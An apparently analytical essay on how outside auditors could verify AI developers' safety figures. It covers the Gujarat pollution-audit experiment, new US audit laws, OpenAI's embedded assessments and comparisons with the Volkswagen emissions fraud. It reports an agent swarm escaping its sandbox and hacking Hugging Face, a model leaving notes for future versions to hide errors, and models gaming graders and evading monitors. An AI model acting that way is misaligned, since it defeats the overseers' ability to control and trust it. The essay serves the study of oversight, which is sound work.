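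The experiment tested the changes as a package, so the researchers can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when auditors began to earn a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Around 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the reform did not clearly change this. The experiment also ran for only two years, and over a longer period backcheckers might start colluding with the auditors. The researchers estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but describe these figures as far from definitive.

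### What AI auditing could copy

Random assignment would need some changes, because there are few frontier developers and few firms able to audit them. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in Gujarat, whereas an AI regulator might have a list of six. It could still draw one at random for each developer, after excluding those with a conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as in finance. AI auditors seem to need this time too, so each might serve for three years, during which the developer could not dismiss it.

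Central payment, in which a regulator charges developers a levy and pays auditors a set fee, would be easier to copy. The fee would have to cover the cost of the work, since an auditor who loses money by reading transcripts will probably read fewer of them.

Repeat measurements may suit AI better than pollution. A factory's emissions can change in the ten days between two visits, whereas a developer that keeps the model snapshot and the transcripts can give a second team exactly the same evidence. If only five developers were audited each year, rechecking 20% of audits would cover just one developer, so it would be better to recheck a random 20% of the figures in every audit. If an auditor had falsified ten figures, the chance that none of them would be rechecked would then be about 11% (0.8¹⁰).

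Paying auditors for accuracy could work for counts, such as the number of violations in a set of transcripts. It is less suitable for judgements, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because nobody has a verified answer to compare them with. Paying auditors to agree with a second team might just teach both teams to give the conventional answer.

Even under the reform, plants in Gujarat knew the dates of the auditors' visits in advance and could run their filters harder on those days. An AI developer that knows when an audit will happen could similarly tighten its safeguards temporarily. Auditors could reduce this risk by also testing the released model unannounced, through ordinary customer accounts.

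### What the law requires

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must retain an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, which neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move towards independent verification.

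The audit may not cover the test data. A summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says the audit checks compliance with the developer's own frontier AI framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines such a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. If the developer promises in its framework that people will check a random sample of the grader's verdicts, the auditor would have to look for evidence that they did. If the developer promises only "rigorous evaluation", the auditor could confirm that evaluations took place without recounting any results. Developers would then have an incentive to keep their frameworks vague, as they do under SB 53, because a vague framework would make the audit easier.

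According to Carahsoft, the auditor in Illinois must have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be public within 30 days. Those rules limit the developer's ability to suppress unfavorable findings. But the developer still hires the auditor, so it keeps the power to choose one, which did so much damage in Gujarat. The maximum penalty for a first violation is also small, at $1 million, or less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer required to have an audit.

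California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, and neither forces a developer to hire one. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a way of designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, called this a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. Under the text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers need not use these organizations. They have some reason to, because a court may treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

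SB 813 lets a designated organisation take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An auditor could meet that definition by examining a company's procedures without checking its test data. Designated organisations must describe their methods to the state each year, so outsiders will at least be able to see whether those methods include checking data.

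The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Auditors may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and may not retaliate against whistleblowers on their staff. Earlier drafts barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature's summary of the final version mentions such a ban only during the audit. The law largely leaves open whether auditors check data or procedures.

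Most of these protections resemble those Gujarat had when its auditors were reporting false figures. Certification, removal for misconduct and limits on conflicts of interest are worth having, but they still let the company choose its auditor. California's ban on fees that depend on the result seems to go further than Gujarat's old rules did in practice, though a company could still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again.

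The EU's code of practice normally requires external tests, which produce new evidence, but it doesn't require the evaluators to check the data behind the developer's own figures. The AI Office can ask to see some of that data.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Whether an auditor sees test data or only policies will therefore depend on what each company agrees to.

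None of these measures, as described, clearly requires an auditor to recompute a published safety figure from the original transcripts. Lawmakers could add that duty without choosing a threshold or a test, by requiring the auditor to recount the results, look for unreported runs and regrade a random sample.

### Objections to compulsory audits

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405, arguing that nobody has agreed what a good AI audit is. Citizen Portal reported that the Chamber's representative told a legislative hearing that the bill was "premature" and that a registry without clear standards would produce audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition testified in favour of the bill, comparing AI audits to financial ones and saying that businesses could not work without audited financial statements.

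Investors rely on audited accounts, but financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to apply, and AI auditors have nothing as settled. This lack of rules is a serious problem for validation, since two competent auditors could disagree about whether a biology test is realistic enough. It is a much smaller problem for verification, because an auditor needs no industry standard to establish that a developer did ten runs and reported one. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies, which could develop standards as the field learns.

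A shortage of auditors is harder to solve. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date in Illinois leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Firms could pool specialists through subcontracting or consortia, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, so that one team doesn't have to cover biology, cybersecurity and governance alone. More people can recount and regrade results than can design a test of weapons knowledge. But a small market makes independence harder to achieve, because the few people who understand frontier models have often worked for the developers or hope to.

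Developers also worry about leaks, with good reason. A leak from a financial audit mainly harms the client, but a stolen model or a set of working jailbreaks could harm many other people. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and letting only a few team members, under strict confidentiality agreements, see the most dangerous material. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and people they hire to test their network security.

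Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how such arrangements can produce useful results. In Gujarat, auditors could enter the plants and measure whatever the rules required, but under the old system they still reported that plants complied when they did not. An AI audit report should therefore describe more than the auditor's access. It should state which claim the auditor examined, which records it read, what it asked for and didn't get, and what finding would have led it to conclude that the developer had missed its target.

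## What outside evaluators have checked so far

No outside evaluator seems yet to have published a recount of a safety figure from a developer's system card. Outsiders have run their own tests on unreleased models, reviewed developers' arguments and, since the summer of 2026, worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, planned to start a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations in early December 2026, so its findings can't appear before 2027. (Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends.)

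### Outside tests in 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about critical capabilities or safeguards, or add evidence about them. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that, until recently, companies brought in outsiders only shortly before a model's launch.

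In a survey answer published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the outside testers of its o3 model. They received early snapshots of o3 as well as the final launch candidates, so they could see whether late training had changed a result. OpenAI said it reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which left it to decide which findings to include.

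In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's team had early access to study the system's design and red-teamed it after release. The team found two new security flaws and at first thought attackers could not use them, but after more analysis it built an attack that worked about half the time.

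Tests like these can contradict a developer's claim, but they reveal little about how the developer produced its own figures. For example, TecnoAndroid reports that John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, argued that outsiders need training data and evaluation logs to find out whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of shutdown resistance. Suppose two models each accept shutdown in all 100 test scenarios, but one of them was trained on nearly identical scenarios. An outsider who sees only the answers would give both models the same score, although that score is much weaker evidence of how the model trained on similar scenarios would behave elsewhere.

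### METR's work at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. Such a review mainly tests the developer's argument, not the figures behind it.

METR has had employee-like access at Anthropic since 15 October 2026 and published a report on the pace of development there on 5 November. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on how much AI has sped up progress. The company has a stake in the result, so an outside estimate is valuable, and an evaluator with access to internal records can question the company's own estimates.

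According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a recent report on how much Anthropic had used AI to speed up model development raised concern about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI by itself.

Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report and defended doing so. Some redaction is reasonable because training methods and research plans are trade secrets. But where a redaction removes the numbers behind an estimate, readers can't verify the estimate themselves and have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is still an improvement, because METR doesn't sell the model.

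### Inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox during cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They initially had two days on site and were invited back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

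The investigators had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators were using a model much as developers use a grader, with the same risk of unnoticed mistakes. They had only six days, which left little time to check a sample of the agents' work by hand.

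METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, also ran a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, examining the internal system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story, reports that each organisation sent one researcher. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked under escort on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building.

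METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, which would have required trying the same techniques on the repaired system. They also assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. The pilot is therefore good evidence that the July system had flaws, but it provides little evidence of how well the current one works.

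Flaws in a monitoring system can also make safety figures misleading. Suppose a developer reports that its monitors flagged five serious incidents in a million sessions of internal use. If an agent could act without the monitors noticing, five is only a minimum. Correcting the count for the share of incidents that the monitors usually catch would fail if the agents most determined to misbehave were also the best at avoiding the monitors, because the worst incidents would be the most likely to be missing.

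OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two organisations could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers can't judge how much these affected the summary. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. Keeping the details of a weakness secret is sensible, especially before anyone has checked the fix, but OpenAI could have let the evaluators describe what kind of information it had removed.

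### From Altman's pledge to four agreements

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access, after Anthropic had promised the same. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay makes sense for a weakness that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that a developer miscounted its refusals.

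In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, and set out what it thought an outside team would need to do it. Mother Jones reports that METR wanted evaluators to have about as much access to code and infrastructure (including training code and simulation tools) as an employee studying similar questions would have.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, OpenAI would provide model snapshots, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and conversations with staff. The announcement includes protocols on security, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. OpenAI linked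 the work to its commitments under the White House accord.

The four agreements cover different work. Transluce will examine OpenAI's evaluations, and Apollo will assess claims about whether models secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in one training run. Goodfire will help OpenAI study what happens inside its models.

### Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations

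Transluce's review comes closest to an audit of evaluation data that a company controls itself. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and assess the scope and quality of the alignment evaluations the company runs late in development, including how well these tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the team will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw written reasoning. It may review selected evaluations, many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. It can also run some of its own tests on these models.

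With this access, Transluce could verify a published figure by counting the results behind it again, and validate it by trying new tasks on the same model. The agreement does not guarantee that Transluce will check any particular figure.

Transluce will see only selected evaluations. Imagine that OpenAI has 40 alignment evaluations, four of them badly flawed, and that Transluce reviews ten. If Transluce drew the ten at random, it would still have a 30% chance of missing all four (30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37). If OpenAI chooses the ten, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate that chance. A complete list of evaluations would solve this problem by letting Transluce draw its own sample, without giving it access to everything. A complete list of runs would also help it find out whether OpenAI had repeated a test and reported the best result.

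Transluce can ask for more access during the review, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse, since readers would learn of it. Disagreements can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

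OpenAI has itself published an account of the strengths and weaknesses of these tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes three main methods:

- **Fixed tests.** OpenAI gives successive models the same tasks to see whether a known problem has improved. The tests for GPT-6.2 cover, among other things, bypassing restrictions, misleading users and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents.
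- **Observation of real work.** Monitors look for misbehaviour during training and internal use. They may miss some of it, and the work of OpenAI's researchers may not resemble that of other users.
- **Adversarial search.** OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to look for ways a model might misbehave. When they find a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI can build a new test to cover it.

In one study, OpenAI compared how models behaved in tests and in real use. Some models often "metagamed", meaning they reasoned about the test and what the evaluator wanted. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, because one might expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use.

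These findings support comparisons between models more than they support a fixed target. Suppose one model ignores warnings in 6% of test cases and 2% of real ones, while another does so in 3% and 1%. The test ranks them correctly. But if the target were a maximum of 2%, both would fail the test despite meeting the target in real use. A different test could err the other way and make an unsafe model look acceptable.

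Transluce could test OpenAI's account of these limits, but the announcement of its access mentions only transcripts from training and evaluation, not records of real use. It would probably need to request those records too to check whether a test predicts real behaviour. It might also examine how OpenAI replays real conversations with a new model. In tasks that use tools, another model imitates the tools' responses, and OpenAI acknowledges that the new model can sometimes tell from inconsistencies in them that the environment is artificial.

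Transluce controls what it writes, subject to two restrictions. OpenAI can see the report before publication and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. OpenAI also bars Transluce from publishing results about models available only inside the company. If an evaluation worked on released models but failed to catch deception in an unreleased one, Transluce could not publish that failure. The Safety and Security Committee would learn about it, because the committee will receive the complete findings.

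That is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know how OpenAI manages its newest systems. It matters less for a figure in a released model's system card, because Transluce could still publish its results for that model, though a redaction might remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will record its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

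Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover computing, equipment and workspace. This removes one of the incentives that affected auditors in Gujarat, who were chosen and paid by the factories they inspected. Transluce still isn't fully independent, because OpenAI controls access and Transluce hopes to build a larger programme of embedded evaluation. The two plan a second assessment in early 2027. According to thezvi, it would last about eight weeks, cover more models and include information on how test results affect release decisions. That prospect gives Transluce a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, but Transluce's promise to report refused requests helps protect against that pressure.

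### The four claims Apollo will assess

Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. thezvi quotes the four claims that they will assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert these mechanisms.
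2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Observers could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo can examine the claim about training by looking at reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive relevant code and data, the rewards from training runs and the available reasoning, and will be able to question intermediate versions of the models. Suppose a model fails 1,000 tasks and hides 100 of those failures but admits the rest. If the hidden failures earned an average reward of 0.6 and the admitted ones 0.2, training would encourage the model to hide its mistakes, whatever its developers intended.

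OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol had begun to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Earlier joint research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for as reinforcement learning progresses.

The claim about evaluations is harder to establish, because a failure to find subversion may only mean that the evaluators didn't look hard enough. Apollo's earlier tests found no sandbagging in GPT-5.5, but the model often seemed to detect that it might be in a test. Access to unreleased versions and training records should help, because Apollo can check whether a suspicious behaviour appeared earlier in training and was no longer visible later.

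Evidence from internal use comes from real work, but serious misconduct might be very rare. If models attempted subversion 20 times in a million internal sessions and Apollo read a random 10,000 of them, it would have an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing none of the attempts. It would need monitors to search the other 990,000 sessions, so its conclusion would depend on how well the monitors worked. METR and Redwood's findings show why Apollo can't assume they work well.

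Apollo therefore needs to show that observers could detect the reasoning behind subversion before it can put much weight on finding no attempts. If a model can plan subversion without leaving signs in its written reasoning, evaluations and internal records that show no subversion are both weaker evidence of safety. Apollo might test this by instructing a model to plan something covert and counting how often a monitor notices. However, a model following instructions may write its plan down more openly than one with its own reason to hide it.

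OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims and to particular models and periods. It may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data simply because they could be unfavourable, but Apollo may have trouble telling whether it has kept this commitment, since much of an AI company's safety data could plausibly count as intellectual property.

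Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims. It will describe its methods and conclusions and say which questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee says that a team abandoned a test after a bad result. Apollo could publish this if it found the abandoned test in the records. Otherwise it would need OpenAI's attestation, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken recollections, but it also lets the company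 keep some true statements out of the report.

### METR's and Goodfire's work at OpenAI

METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed. It will be able to sample the run's model snapshots, training and evaluation transcripts, and monitoring records. thezvi reports that METR will set its own priorities and run its own experiments within the agreed limits. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed on a further assessment of the monitors but have not yet settled its scope.

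METR's review of the training transcripts could be a useful check on OpenAI's evaluations. If METR found a type of misconduct that none of the company's tests covered, that would show a gap in those tests. Finding no such misconduct would not rule out problems in other runs. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the review's scope is narrower than METR proposed in October. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as its example.

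Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help OpenAI find the causes of unwanted behaviour. According to ITPro, their primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. thezvi compares this to contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but an organisation that helps a developer fix its models isn't in a good position to audit the result.

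### Do the terms meet the pledge?

Critics argue that OpenAI has given much less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio reports that when approached by an employee OpenAI hasn't approved, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

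These restrictions affect how well outsiders can check data. Employees might mention an unlogged test in a message to a colleague or in an interview, and evaluators would then know what to look for. Von Arx similarly says that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI employee, said he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer. He and two other former safety researchers, all closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, said in statements that thezvi reproduced that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. OpenAI had recently dismissed all three, ostensibly over information shared during an outside safety collaboration. They have relevant knowledge, but their dismissal may have made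 them less sympathetic to the company. The dismissals could also make current employees more reluctant to speak to an evaluator, even one OpenAI has approved.

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can approve individual assessors and that the terms vary so much between organisations. The magazine isn't a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The objection to approval is the weaker one, at least for Transluce, whose staff OpenAI can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as any company would want to before showing outsiders its unreleased models. OpenAI's control over which evaluations, models and employees assessors see is a bigger problem, because that control can directly influence the findings.

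thezvi adds that none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator might find that a test for deception is well designed without checking whether OpenAI ran it before every release, as a policy might require. People who want to know whether a developer met a target need answers to both questions.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can ask the company for statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

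OpenAI has some reason for caution. CNA reports that AI developers worry evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. METR, an outside evaluator, works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI could show an evaluator a complete list of test runs and still protect its trade secrets.

The assessors don't claim to have the access Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee, and Apollo presents its pilot as a first step towards broader rights. Apollo thinks a truly independent evaluation requires access to all useful data, logs and documentation, even if the developer tries to hide unfavourable information. OpenAI has therefore not met the pledge on the present terms, and it is less clear whether it is moving towards doing so. Transluce's planned second assessment suggests that it is, but thezvi notes that OpenAI cited the White House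 accord in its announcement without mentioning Altman's pledge. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's scope extremely narrow but considered the collaborations a reasonable first step. A better indication will be whether the 2027 agreement lets Transluce choose the evaluations it reviews and publish findings about internal models.

The table compares the engagements at OpenAI. The entries for the four agreements of November 2026 describe what OpenAI and the assessors have planned.

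| Engagement | Did outsiders see raw test data? | Did they repeat tests or run new ones? | Who controlled publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing of o3, 2025 | They produced their own data from early and near-final versions | New tests | OpenAI chose which findings to include in the system card |
| METR and another nonprofit on the Hugging Face attack, 2026 | They reviewed records of the incident, largely with AI agents | No, they investigated a past event | The investigators published a report |
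| METR and Redwood on internal monitoring, July to August 2026 | They saw code and documentation | New tests of the monitoring system | They published a broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and they could not independently disclose the redactions |
| Transluce on alignment evaluations, from December 2026 | Yes, transcripts and selected evaluations | It may run some of its own tests | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
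| Apollo on subversion, four months | Yes, relevant evaluation results and training records | It may run its own tests | Apollo, but OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence |
| METR on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Yes, a sample of transcripts and monitoring records | It may run its own experiments | OpenAI's protocols provide for a disclosure period before publication |
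| Goodfire on model internals | It will analyse models and training runs | New analyses | Goodfire will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

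## How other regulated industries check self-measured data

Carmakers, drug companies, nuclear plants and water companies, like AI developers, produce much of the data that others use to judge them. In each of those four industries, the law punishes false reporting, and officials repeat or check some of the measurements. Even so, Volkswagen deceived American regulators about its diesel cars for at least six years, and the English company Southern Water manipulated its waste-water samples for about seven.

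| | Vehicle emissions (US) | Medicines and devices (US) | Nuclear power (US) | Waste water (England) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test? | The regulator | The company, often after talks with the regulator | An industry body, with the regulator's approval | The regulators |
| Who runs it? | The carmaker | Clinics that the company recruits | The plant | The water company |
| Who keeps the raw records? | The carmaker | The clinics and the company | The plant | The water company |
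| Who repeats or checks it? | The regulator, for a share of vehicles | The regulator, by reanalysing data and visiting clinics | Inspectors, using plant records | The regulators, by requesting records and inspecting sites |
| What can expose a false figure later? | Tests of cars in use | Harm to patients, whistleblowers | Accidents, equipment failures | Pollution, internal records |
| What can a false figure cost? | Fines, recalls, prosecution | Loss of approval, fines, prosecution | Extra inspections, enforcement action | Repayments, fines, prosecution |

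### Vehicle emissions

A carmaker can't sell a model in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), an audit by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, describes the five standard tests the EPA prescribes. They simulate city driving, highway driving, aggressive driving, a hot day with the air conditioning on, and a cold day. The car drives on rollers in a laboratory while equipment collects its exhaust. The city test lasts 1,874 seconds, and the regulations specify how the car must speed up and slow down throughout.

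The carmaker runs the tests and sends in the results. It must also disclose any part of the design that adjusts the emission controls in response to conditions such as temperature or speed. Any such part that weakens the controls in normal driving is an illegal "defeat device" unless it does so for a permitted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage.

The EPA then repeats some of the carmaker's tests in its own laboratory, choosing some vehicles at random and targeting others. The EPA says it repeats 10% to 15% of the tests. Carmakers must also run some of these confirmatory tests themselves. Under federal rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, if the fuel economy in a carmaker's confirmatory test differs from the original by 3% or more, the carmaker must test again or, for fuel economy purposes, accept the lower figure.

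Checks continue after the cars are on the road. An EPA rule (1999) made certification cheaper and gave carmakers more control over production timing, but also required them to test cars in use. Since 2004, they have tested privately owned cars at 10,000 and 50,000 miles. A failure leads to more tests and possibly a recall. Anyone can download the results, except for confidential business information, from EPA's *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program Data for Light-Duty Vehicles*. According to EPA's *Vehicle Certification and Compliance Testing*, the agency's laboratory also tests used vehicles, usually one to seven years old.

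Volkswagen got past all these checks. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that fully turned on the emission controls only during tests. On the road, the 2.0-litre cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and the 3.0-litre cars up to nine times. The software recognised a test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

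If the EPA had repeated all of Volkswagen's tests instead of 10% to 15%, the cars would still have passed, because their software recognised the standard tests. Repeat tests could therefore verify Volkswagen's laboratory figures, but the figures were not a valid measure of how much the cars polluted in normal use.

Outsiders exposed the problem by testing vehicles on the road as well as in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel vehicles (a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5). The 2014 results prompted the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to investigate. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* says that Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation.

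The regulators still did not know how widely Volkswagen had used such devices. On 2 November 2015, the EPA accused the company of using a similar device in 3.0-litre vehicles from model years 2014 to 2016. On 19 November, Volkswagen officials told the agency that the device had been in all the company's American 3.0-litre diesels since 2009.

The EPA told the auditors that it missed the fraud because diesel cars were a very small part of the market, Volkswagen had hidden the software, and the agency relied on standard tests that could not detect it. Fox Business' *Audit* reports that outside experts had told the auditors there were no clear red flags. But the EPA had known about defeat devices for decades. In 1974, it took action against Volkswagen for failing to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars, and a 1995 case against General Motors involved 470,000 Cadillacs and other cars. This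 history gave the EPA good reason to look for cars that behaved differently outside the standard tests, even if it had no particular reason to suspect these diesels.

In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. It also agreed to pay $1.5 billion to resolve civil claims, including claims of customs fraud. The two payments total about $7,300 per car. Prosecutors indicted six executives and employees.

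A week after its first accusation in September 2015, the EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices. It now supplements the standard tests with "special testing", which includes altered versions of those tests, new tests, and exhaust measurements taken on the road with portable equipment. A car that is clean only during the published test should fail when the test changes. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that special testing had already caught other carmakers breaking the rules, and recommended giving it a formal role. The standard tests are still useful because carmakers need to know in advance what they must achieve and laboratories need to compare results.

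### Medicines and diagnostic devices

Companies that want to sell a medicine in the United States usually design and pay for its trials themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limits how much they can change after seeing the results. Before a trial begins, the company writes a protocol that specifies who can take part, what the researchers will measure and how they will analyse it. For most trials beyond the earliest stage, the company or another responsible party must also register the trial in a public database, generally within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. Outsiders can then notice if the trial's main measure changes or its results never appear.

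For a new drug, the FDA normally receives data on each patient, so its statisticians can redo the company's analysis. Its inspectors also visit some of the trial clinics and compare the reported data with patients' records, which the clinics must keep for years. A doctor who falsifies data can lose the right to run trials.

Medical devices go through a similar but more varied process. IDx-DR, for example, is an AI system that had to meet numerical targets. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. A clinic uploads pictures taken with a specified camera. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the software then recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. The company submitted its request to FDA on 12 January 2018 (FDA, *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*), and the agency cleared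 the system that April.

The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of diabetic retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. The system's operators completed standard training before the trial. The researchers judged the software against diagnoses made by a separate institution, the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the system, describes in *AI diagnostic system accuracy holds up to industry standards* how certified photographers took wide-angle, three-dimensional photographs and cross-sectional scans for these diagnoses. The reading centre found that 198 participants had more than mild retinopathy.

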